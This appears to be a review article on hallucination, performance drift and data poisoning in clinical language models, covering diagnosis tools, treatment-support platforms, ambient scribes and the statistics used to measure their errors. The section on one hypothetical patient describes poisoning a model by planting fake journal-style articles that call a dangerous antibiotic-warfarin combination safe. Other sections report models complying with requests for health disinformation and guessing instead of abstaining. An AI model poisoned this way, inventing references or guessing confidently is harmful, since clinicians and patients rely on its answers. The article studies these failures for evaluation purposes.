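# Hallucination, performance drift and data poisoning in clinical large language models, and how each is measured

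## Clinical language models and three ways they can fail

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one fragment at a time, following statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known examples. A clinical language model is one, general or medically trained, that health workers use for diagnosis, treatment support or documentation.

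Hallucination is output presented as fact that is false or that its source does not support. Performance drift is a change in how well a model performs after deployment, whether because the vendor altered the model or because medicine changed. Data poisoning occurs when someone deliberately puts false or manipulated material in a model's training data. Researchers mostly study and test for these failures separately, although any of them can produce the same wrong sentence on a doctor's screen.

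### How a language model produces an answer

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, developers run trillions of tokens through the model, most of them from the web. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

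That formula does not include truth, so training on a false sentence about a drug changes the weights to make that sentence more likely, just as training on a true one does. The models are useful in large part because sound medical statements usually outnumber false ones in the training text.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not much help in a clinic. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, describe how researchers adapt general models to medicine with biomedical text and further instruction examples. Some clinical systems, though, do without medical fine-tuning.

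After training, the weights stay fixed until somebody changes them. What varies from one use to the next is the prompt: the user's question, any text that comes with it (a consultation transcript, say, or a patient record), and instructions that the vendor or hospital adds out of the user's sight. From the prompt the model computes a score *z* for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

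p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities (a step called sampling), adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If one drug name scores two points above another, it is about 7 times as likely to be drawn at a temperature of 1 and about 55 times as likely at 0.5. The less likely drug can still be drawn at any temperature above zero, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt (run-to-run variation). Many current models use the same procedure to generate a long stretch of working before the answer.

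Retrieval-augmented generation adds passages from a document library to the model's prompt. In a common version, the software splits guidelines, journal articles or hospital protocols into passages and computes for each one a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest, adds them to the prompt and instructs the model to answer from them, usually with citations. A hospital can then update the model's answers by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

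The model still generates the answer token by token, however, and can mix the retrieved passages with what it learned in pretraining. Felix Busch of the Technical University of Munich told Arnett, who reported on hospital chatbots for the trade magazine *24x7*, that "retrieval can fail silently." The library may be incomplete or out of date, and the answer will read just as smoothly. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for hospitals to check the quality of the retrieval, the age of the sources and whether the citations support the text.

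### Diagnosis, treatment support and documentation

A model used for diagnosis takes a history or a written case and lists possible conditions. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE system on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before the visit. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it, but none had to. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before seeing the patient. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the chart. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%.

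Those results are good, but the cases were fairly low-risk because triage staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The clinic's staff also wrote more practical and cost-effective management plans than AMIE did. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no medical fine-tuning and a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The study took place from April to November 2025, so the model's built-in knowledge was three to ten months old when patients used it.

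OpenEvidence, a web platform for clinicians, is an example of treatment support. Martyniuk and McNeil (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, describe a search aid that takes a clinical question in ordinary language, along with any patient details the clinician adds, and returns an answer with references. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, classes it as retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources. The New York Times described a doctor who was reassured by the platform's reliance on peer-reviewed material and came to treat it as "a consultant, a thought partner". His reassurance is only partly justified, because a curated library limits what the search can find but does not determine what the model will generate from it.

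The typical documentation product is the ambient scribe, which turns a recorded conversation into a draft note. At Stanford Health Care, as *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes, the clinician records the visit on a phone app, and within minutes Microsoft's DAX Copilot fills in four sections of the note: history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan. The clinician then reviews the draft. Unlike dictation software, which only transcribes what a doctor deliberately says to it, a scribe also interprets the encounter. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, warns that it can therefore omit details, attribute them to the wrong person or fabricate them. Scribes are attractive because they could save time. A study of 8,581 clinicians at five US centres by Rotenstein and colleagues, summarised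 in the same review, associated scribe adoption with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight scheduled hours.

Patil and colleagues place autonomous diagnosis, treatment recommendations and dosing among the higher-risk uses. They place draft notes among the lower-risk ones because a clinician reviews the text before it reaches the chart, so the ranking depends on that review happening. They add that AI scribes may insert unsupported details or garble the timing of events, and that a hurried reader may miss these errors.

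Estimates of how widely clinicians use these tools vary by source. The American Medical Association (AMA) polled physicians in January and February 2026. According to the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 who answered the relevant question had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reported 81% by including the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. The question covered AI of every kind, so the share using language models is probably lower. Physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%), for billing codes, charts or visit notes (28%), and for help with diagnosis (17%). By November, more than half of physicians in another survey said they used AI daily, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Despite concerns, AI becomes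 daily fixture in physician workflows*. That survey came from Doximity, which offers its own AI tools.

Hospital adoption figures need similarly careful interpretation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of the non-federal acute care hospitals in a national survey had generative AI in their electronic record system in 2024. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reports that 62.6% of the 2,784 US hospitals on Epic, the largest record system, had adopted an ambient scribe in June 2025. The 62.6% includes every hospital in a health system that had a scribe or was still installing one, even if only some of the system's sites had the tool.

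Usage logs are firmer evidence of use than self-report. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 *JAMA* paper on about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, particularly about treatment and management, accounted for 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. The blog essay *When the answer will be there* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) adds that three of the paper's authors came from OpenEvidence and that the paper did not measure whether the answers were right.

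The logs also cast doubt on OpenEvidence's claim that about 400,000 US physicians use it daily. The study covered 556,200 physicians in total, so some 72% of them would have to log on every day. A more serious safety concern is that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, where they are least likely to notice a wrong answer. According to Nonalgorithmic, such questions made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and at least 35% in every other specialty.

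### One patient, three faults

A hypothetical 72-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that allows clots to form in the heart. She takes metoprolol to slow her pulse and warfarin to prevent clots. Too little warfarin leaves her at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause bleeding in her brain or gut, so her doctor keeps her INR, a measure of how slowly her blood clots, between 2 and 3. Many common medicines can push it out of that range. Kim and colleagues list wrong doses and drug interactions among the errors that can lead directly to life-threatening outcomes.

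A patient visits the clinic with a bladder infection, and an AI scribe records the visit. The only medicines she mentions are warfarin and metoprolol, but the draft note also lists low-dose aspirin. This is a hallucination, an error introduced when the model generates text. Heart patients in the training text very often take aspirin, so the model gives "aspirin" a substantial probability after "warfarin, metoprolol and" even if nobody mentioned it, and this time the sampling step selected it. If the doctor signs the note, the next clinician will read that the patient takes two drugs that promote bleeding, and may stop the wrong one.

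The doctor also describes the case to a treatment-support tool, using her standard prompt for such patients. The tool recommends nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic with little effect on warfarin, and an INR check within the week. The patient recovers. In April the vendor replaces the model behind the tool, and in May the infection returns. Given the same prompt, the tool now recommends trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and doesn't mention warfarin. That antibiotic blocks a liver enzyme that clears warfarin from the body, so the patient's INR could rise to a dangerous level within days.

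Performance drift develops over time, even when the clinic does nothing differently. One cause is a vendor's update to the model. Patil and colleagues note that vendors of continuously updated models do not always disclose even a precise version identifier. A model that is never updated also falls behind as guidelines change.

Now suppose there was no update, but two years earlier somebody had posted articles online, in the style of journal papers, claiming that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is safe with warfarin and needs no extra monitoring. A developer's crawler collected them, and pretraining shifted the model's weights towards the claim. The tool recommends the combination because its training data contained a planted falsehood, and the fault was present before the clinic bought the product. Attackers can also tamper with fine-tuning data or the weights themselves.

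Hallucination, performance drift and data poisoning can all produce the same wrong advice. A model might generate "Start trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole and continue warfarin at the current dose" because of a chance error in an otherwise sound model, because an update changed its usual answer, or because planted articles influenced it. The sampling procedure and confident style are the same in each case, so a reader cannot tell from the text which fault caused the error. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, received similarly confident answers when it asked chatbots whether staff could place an electrosurgical return electrode over a patient's shoulder blade. Arnett reported that several models answered yes, although that position can increase the risk of burns.

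Telling the three failures apart takes evidence beyond a single output, which a doctor with a patient waiting does not have. Running the prompt twenty times would reveal an error caused by random sampling, because most of the other answers would differ. Comparing the output with answers saved in March would reveal an error caused by the update. Poisoning is much harder to establish from inside a clinic, because it takes access to the training data or to a matched control, which is a model trained identically except that true statements replace the false ones.

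The categories also overlap. Hallucination is a type of output, drift is a change between two dates, and poisoning is a cause. A poisoned model that recommends the dangerous combination is also hallucinating, and an update that brings in poisoned data produces drift. A study that counts hallucinations may therefore include some effects of drift or poisoning without anyone recognizing them.

### Measuring errors and agreement

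Studies of these failures rely on the same few statistics. Suppose a physician checks 100 statements in draft notes and finds 10 errors. An automatic detector checks the same statements and flags 12, of which 8 are errors and 4 are correct. It misses 2 errors and leaves the other 86 correct statements unflagged.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (or recall) | Share of real errors that the detector flags | 8 / 10 | 80% |
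| Specificity | Share of correct statements that it leaves unflagged | 86 / 90 | 96% |
| Precision | Share of flags that point to real errors | 8 / 12 | 67% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity | 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) | 0.73 |

F1 stays close to the lower of sensitivity and precision. A detector that flagged all 100 statements would have 100% sensitivity but 10% precision, so its F1 would be 0.18.

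Precision also depends on how common errors are, so a figure from one study may not hold in another. If the same detector checks 1,000 statements, 10 of which contain errors, it still catches 8 but raises about 44 false alarms. Its precision drops to 15%, although its sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. A detector that performs well on a test set with many errors can therefore produce mostly false warnings in a clinic where errors are rare.

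Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two physicians label the 100 statements. One marks 10 as errors and the other marks 12, with 8 in common, so they agree on 94 statements. Two people marking at random at those rates would both mark a statement 1.2% of the time (0.10 × 0.12) and both pass it 79.2% of the time (0.90 × 0.88), for a chance agreement of 80.4%. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The raw agreement of 94% looks stronger because it includes agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually score detectors against physicians' labels, so when the physicians' kappa is low, a detector's sensitivity or precision depends partly on whose labels the researchers chose.

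## Hallucination in answers about diagnosis and treatment

Published hallucination rates for medical answers range from under 10% to about 90%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tests rather than in the models. Some researchers put a false detail in the question and count how often a model accepts it. Others check answers against a textbook or look up the references a model supplies. These counts have different denominators, so a rate of 30% on one test can be a better result than 10% on another.

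### False details planted in the question

A planted-detail test puts one invented medical detail in the prompt and checks whether the model accepts it. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. Each case contained a made-up laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives two examples, a lab test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Six models produced 5,400 outputs under three conditions, which were default settings, a prompt with an added caution, and a temperature of 0. The researchers counted an output as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining what a high neurostatin level suggests.

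Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. The caution lowered the average from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o, the best performer, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference. If the most likely continuation describes neurostatin as a real test, removing randomness only makes the model produce that continuation more reliably.

The 66% is the chance that a model accepts a false premise once somebody has supplied one. The share of ordinary answers that contain an error is a different quantity:

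overall error rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

Here *f* is the share of questions that contain a false detail, *a* is the share of those questions on which the model accepts the detail, and *b* is the error rate on questions without one. Omar and colleagues measured *a*. If *f* were 1%, an *a* of 66% would add 0.66 errors per hundred questions. Any other errors would depend on *b*, which a planted-detail test does not measure.

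False details sometimes reach clinical models by accident. A patient misremembers a diagnosis, or a scribe adds aspirin to a medication list by mistake and the list is pasted into a treatment-support tool. Mahmud Omar, the lead author, said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that false details mislead chatbots "whether those errors are intentional or accidental". Real mistakes are often harder to catch than an invented test like neurostatin. A model could in principle recognize that the test doesn't exist, but nothing in its training can show that this patient doesn't take aspirin.

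The design also had no way to penalise a model for doubting real details. Every case contained an invented detail, so a model that questioned every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly, even if it would also have questioned real but rare tests. The drop from 66% to 44% shows that the caution made models reject more false details, but its effect on true ones is unknown.

Newer models have since replaced all six. In May and June 2026, Allaf and Ozcan ran a similar test, reported in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026). It included GPT-4o again and four newer models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3. None of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026. Each model answered 100 orthodontics questions without web search. Of these, 55 were ordinary and 45 mentioned something that does not exist, such as a fictitious bracket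 system.

Of the 225 answers to the false-premise questions, 175 (78%) expressed no doubt. The share was 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 91% for Llama 3.3. This is the closest match to Omar and colleagues' measure, although software identified doubt by searching for 36 patterns of wording. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but there is little sign that the problem had gone away by mid-2026. The paper's counts imply that models hedged far more often when the premise was false, in 22% of answers compared with 2.5% for ordinary questions.

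Allaf and Ozcan mainly studied the severity of hallucinations. They counted 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%) as containing a hallucination, largely because a single citation that their software could not verify was enough. In 78 of those answers, the only problem was a citation whose database lookup had failed. By their definition, 65 answers (13.0%) contained errors that could change a treatment decision, including 26.7% of the answers to false-premise questions and 1.8% of the answers to ordinary ones. The 1.8% may be too low, because under the coding rules only answers to false-premise questions could count as inventing a protocol.

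The same 500 answers give a rate of 90% or 13%, depending on what counts as a hallucination. The choice also affects comparisons between models. On the broad count, the models' rates ranged from 73% to 100%, mostly because some models gave many more unverifiable citations than others. On the narrow count, the rates ranged from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed reliably.

Whether a model accepts a false claim also depends on where the claim appears. heise's *Medical False Statements* describes a test of 20 models with more than 3.4 million queries. The researchers used myths from Reddit forums, simulated cases, and real hospital discharge letters into which doctors had inserted bad advice, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. According to heise's headline, the models were more likely to accept claims from doctors than from social media. This is a problem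 for clinical use, where most prompts read as if a doctor wrote them.

A user can also ask for false medical content outright. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, researchers asked seven models to generate health disinformation and found all of them substantially vulnerable, including DeepSeek-R1 and a GPT-4o reasoning model, which had done best at diagnosis and at analysing medical records. Complying with such a request is a different failure from accepting neurostatin. A model may have learned the correct fact and still write the opposite when told to, so better medical knowledge alone would not prevent this failure.

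### Traps in conversations and case reports

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, extended the idea from single questions to conversations and case reports. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to add a trap to realistic medical conversations, and to write questions about published case reports that the reports could not answer. In one original conversation, a user describes severe chest pain and sweating, and the assistant says to call emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress and suggests resting at home, and the user asks for the best way to rest. The model under test then writes the next reply, and passes only if it contradicts the earlier advice, which appears to be its own.

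The benchmark has 4,695 such items. Each has about four pass-or-fail criteria, which Gemini drafted and a panel of 60 physicians reviewed. For the chest pain conversation, the criteria required the reply to urge emergency care and not to recommend home rest alone. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged which criteria each reply met. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria a model failed. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 29.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 33.3%, and Qwen3 had the highest at 59.0%.

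The 29.1% measures how often Claude's replies failed the criteria, not how many replies contained a hallucination. A reply that fails one of three criteria counts as a third of a failure, and some criteria have little to do with false statements. One question asks about a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist, and one of its criteria requires the reply to discuss kidney function. A reply that correctly rejects the index but doesn't mention kidney function still fails that criterion, so the benchmark counts some omissions as hallucinations.

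The rankings are also less certain than they appear, because two of the six models tested were used to run the test. Gemini wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies, and either role could have skewed the scores. A gap of a few points therefore means little, such as the one in case reports, where Gemini failed 32.3% of the criteria and Claude failed 34.6%. In conversations, Claude failed 16.5% and Llama 4 Scout failed 79.3%, a gap much too large to dismiss for that reason.

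### Answers checked against a textbook

*Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) presents a benchmark with no questions designed to trick the model. Llama-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, was given passages from public-domain medical textbooks and wrote one question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators compared the pairs with the passages and found that 1,090 of 5,543 (19.7%) met the paper's definition of hallucination.

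That broad definition covers irrelevant content and failure to follow the instructions as well as false statements. The model also had the source text when it wrote both the question and the answer, so the 19.7% mostly reflects how closely it follows a text, which is different from answering a doctor's question without a textbook page.

The paper also reports that 98.8% of the pairs received the top score for plausibility, and concludes that errors are hard for a non-expert to spot. That may well be true, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because the annotators rated how relevant each pair was to general practice, not how convincing the false answer looked.

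In a second experiment, other models answered the questions. The hallucination rate fell from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters (weights) to 9.3% for one with 70 billion. The 27.1% figure is hard to trace, because the six models the paper names in this comparison all have at least 10 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a rate of 19.7% when it wrote question–answer pairs, about twice the 9.3% rate for answering questions.

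The rate also depended on wording, rising by around six percentage points when a question asked which drug was *not* safe instead of which one was. The models had particular difficulty with requests for complete lists, such as those clinicians make when checking whether a drug is safe for a patient. When the researchers asked for all the contraindications to metformin, a common diabetes drug, six of the eight models left out real ones or added unsupported ones.

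### General and medical models

In the revised version of their paper, Kim and colleagues found that models with extra medical training hallucinated more about medicine than general models did. They compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks from Med-HALT, an existing set of hallucination tests. In three of the tasks, the model has to judge a randomly suggested answer to an exam question, identify that none of the listed options is right, or recognize a nonsense question. The other four test its memory of PubMed, the main index of medical research, for example by giving an article's ID number and asking for the title.

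The median share of hallucination-free responses was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The paper's test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. The difference between the groups is large, but the percentages don't measure how much clinical advice is sound, since four of the seven tasks involve recalling titles and links that a doctor would look up.

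Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad pretraining and reasoning ability rather than narrow medical training. But the medical models were also smaller and mostly older, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of training and reasoning ability from those of size and age. The medical models they describe include PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca, which both came out in April 2023, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood, 2026, *Do No Harm?*). The general models included GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers of these two models do not publish their sizes, but both are almost certainly far larger. MedGemma, another medical model, is recent but also small by comparison.

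Other results suggest that size and age could explain much of the gap. Colelough and colleagues' rates differed by 18 points between the smallest and largest models. Ogundoyin and colleagues scored ten open medical models on an AI-judged scale from 0 to 1. Galactica scored highest, at 0.65. It was the oldest of the ten but by far the largest, with 120 billion parameters. Among the small models, Aloe-Alpha from May 2024 scored 0.59 and ChatDoctor from March 2023 scored 0.20. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to compare a medical model with the general model it was built from, because the difference between the two group medians doesn't separate that effect from those of size and age.

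The effect of step-by-step reasoning is easier to interpret, because Kim and colleagues tested the same models with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step" added to each question. Adding it significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of the comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. A model generates its answer from text that includes its own written reasoning, so it can still correct an early error before it answers. Many current models reason this way by default, so adding the sentence probably helps them less.

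Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than to missing knowledge. If that holds more widely, it would help explain why further training on medical text did so little. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review, advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset.

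### Custom medical chatbots on the web

Patients and clinicians can also use customised chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store, which offers versions of ChatGPT that outside developers have set up for particular purposes, with their own names, instructions and tools. Ogundoyin and colleagues found 6,233 medical chatbots there in January 2026. More than 85% had fewer than 100 conversations, over 90% had no user rating, and one developer had published 690 of them.

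The researchers tested 1,500 of these chatbots: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle and 250 from the bottom. They gave each one a clinical scenario from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and asked the same question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on consistency with the prompt, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability of citations and quality of justification. The final score is the average of the five. About a quarter (25.13%) scored 0.8 or lower, which the researchers treat as a sign of hallucination risk.

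That is a much weaker claim than saying that a quarter of medical chatbots hallucinate. An answer with full marks for everything except citations would average exactly 0.8, even if every word were true. Five chatbots received the lowest possible score, zero, because they declined to give medical advice. Human reviewers agreed with the automated scores for at least 90% of a sample of 300 chatbots, but they used the same metrics, so their agreement does not address either problem. Five answers to one question are also weak evidence of how a chatbot handles other questions.

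Among the 1,000 most used chatbots in the survey, the number of conversations had almost no rank correlation with the accuracy score (−0.03). Reviews did not track accuracy either, so a patient has no good reason to expect better answers from the most used or best-reviewed medical chatbot.

### Invented references

References are easier to check than most medical claims because a reader can look up whether the cited article exists. Allaf and Ozcan cite an early analysis of medical text from ChatGPT in which 47% of the references were fabricated, 46% were real but contained errors, and only 7% were real and accurate.

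The more recent *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three models on March 10, 2026. Seifi and Seyfi asked each of the three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies. They turned off web search and told the models to answer from training data without fabricating anything. Two specialists, who did not know which model had produced which reference, looked up all 300.

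| Model | Any inaccuracy | Major error or fabrication | Complete fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 44% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 66% | 50% |
| All three | 55% | 40% | 28% |

The first column counts errors as minor as a mistyped page number, so the last column is a better measure of fabrication. Results varied widely by topic. Grok-4 fabricated none of its ten references on raised pressure inside the skull, but nine of its ten on complications of a type of brain haemorrhage. A plausible identifier is weak evidence that a reference is real, because nearly half of the fabricated references had one, and in three cases it resolved correctly.

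Tools invent far fewer references when search is switched on. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test in cardiology, none of the tools invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh item, and nine concerned a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had requested 22 articles. Tools seem to start inventing references when they can't find any more real ones. These counts do not include real references that fail to support the sentence they follow.

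### Guessing and abstaining

Seifi and Seyfi always asked for exactly ten references, so a model that could recall only six had to return a short list or make up the other four. Exam questions create a similar choice between guessing and abstaining, and the scoring rule determines which is the better strategy.

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses *k* points, the average is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), and guessing scores better than abstaining only when *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

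The Med-HALT scoring formula that Kim and colleagues describe gives one point for a correct answer and deducts a quarter of a point for any response that does not match it. The formula has no separate category for abstaining, so "I don't know" loses the quarter point too. Even if abstaining scored zero, guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeded 20%, as it does for a blind guess among four options. Tuning a model to do well on tests like this may therefore train it to guess.

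The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and abstentions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

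Because correct answers are not in the denominator, a model with a higher rate can make fewer errors overall. If one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten, it gives about six wrong answers. A second model that answers only 30 correctly and guesses on 11% of the other 70 gives about eight. But the first model is much more likely to guess when it lacks the answer, and a doctor reading a confident reply has no way to tell that it is a guess.

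The questions test general factual recall and involve no patient, so these are not clinical rates. The 59% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of medical questions wrong, or even that it would guess on 59% of the medical questions it cannot answer. To estimate how often it would guess on those, researchers would need to repeat the count with clinical questions and report abstentions separately from errors.

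## Hallucination in clinical notes and record summaries

A clinical note is based on a consultation, and a record summary is based on the patient's chart. Reviewers can check either text against its source without first deciding what is medically true. A statement that contradicts the source or adds to it is a faithfulness error, even if it is medically sound. For example, a scribe makes this error if it writes "advised to stop smoking" after a visit in which nobody gave that advice. Researchers separately count omissions, which are clinically relevant facts in the source that the text leaves out.

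### From speech to signed record

An ambient scribe converts recorded speech into a transcript before it drafts a note. The model that writes the draft usually has only the transcript to work from, so it can rarely correct transcription errors.

Audio recordings miss information that nobody says aloud. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test on 100 simulated medication histories containing 2,160 details. The scribe got 98% of these right with video and 81% with audio alone. Without video, accuracy on the strength and form of each drug fell from 97% to 28%. Most of the extra errors were omissions, which rose from 10 to 358, so the scribe usually marked a detail as missing instead of guessing it.

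Speech recognition adds its own mistakes. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe working in Dutch that transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and turned the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reports no fun. A doctor will notice those mistakes, but may not notice when the software substitutes another drug with a similar name. If the software drops the "no" from "no chest pain", the transcript means the opposite of what the patient said. The software may also have to work out who is speaking (diarisation). When it gets this wrong, a husband's remark about his diabetes can end up in his wife's history.

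The draft can be wrong even if the transcript is right. The cardiology clinic once found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had described their cancer history. A model can also invent examination findings, because a doctor often examines a patient in silence while the notes in its training data nearly always report a result. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, participants reported a note that called a patient's affect (visible mood) "euphoric" when it was not. The same study describes a scribe that correctly turned a question about hearing voices into "denied auditory hallucinations". A useful note needs that kind of rewording, but the rewording can drop a negation.

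In the last step, the clinician checks and signs the note. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official documents, reports that the clearest point of agreement in guidance on AI scribes is that this check is the main safeguard against errors.

### A sentence-by-sentence count

The most detailed count of these errors comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each producing notes for 25 consultations, or 450 notes in total. Most of the transcripts came from a public set of mock primary care consultations. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.

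Fifty doctors checked the notes on a platform called CREOLA, which displays each sentence of the note or transcript beside its closest matches in the other document. Two doctors reviewed each note. They marked any sentence that the transcript did not support as a hallucination, then went through the transcript for clinically relevant content missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The framework then grades the risk of each major error by combining its likelihood with the severity of the possible harm, a method borrowed from medical device safety.

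| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Share of errors judged major | 44% (84) | 16.7% (286) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

A single hallucination is more likely to cause harm than a single omission, as the paper concludes, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The two headline percentages also have different denominators. The 3.45% omission rate is a share of everything anyone said, including greetings and small talk, so the notes must have left out a higher share of the clinically relevant facts.

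Of the 191 hallucinations, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, in which the note contradicted a clinically relevant fact. Another 33 mixed up unrelated topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. Asgari and colleagues consider the negations the most worrying, because a reader who wasn't at the consultation cannot tell which version is true.

Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), followed by the assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms (5.2%). These percentages appear to be shares of all 191 hallucinations (40, 20 and 10), not of the 84 major ones. If so, almost half of the major hallucinations were in the plan, where a colleague looks for instructions. Major omissions mostly concerned the patient's current problem (55%) or their past, medication, family and social history (35%).

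Prompts and workflow made a large difference:

| Change | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New template and detailed style rules (experiment 3 to 8) | 4 to 1 | 24 to 10 | 114 to 74 |
| Extra step that extracts facts first (3 to 5) | 4 to 25 | 24 to 47 | 114 to 188 |
| Better instructions for structured output (6 to 11) | 2 at the end | 61 to 0 | 130 to 54 |

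The prompt in experiment 3 included the line "Every decision you take is life or death". Experiment 8 replaced that line with specific rules, such as recording every important negative finding and writing "unknown" when the transcript did not give a problem's status. In experiment 5, the model broke the transcript into short facts and then wrote the note from them. This made every type of error more common, although step-by-step reasoning had reduced hallucination in the exam-style tests by Kim and colleagues. A plausible explanation is that isolated facts lose the context that shows who said them and about what.

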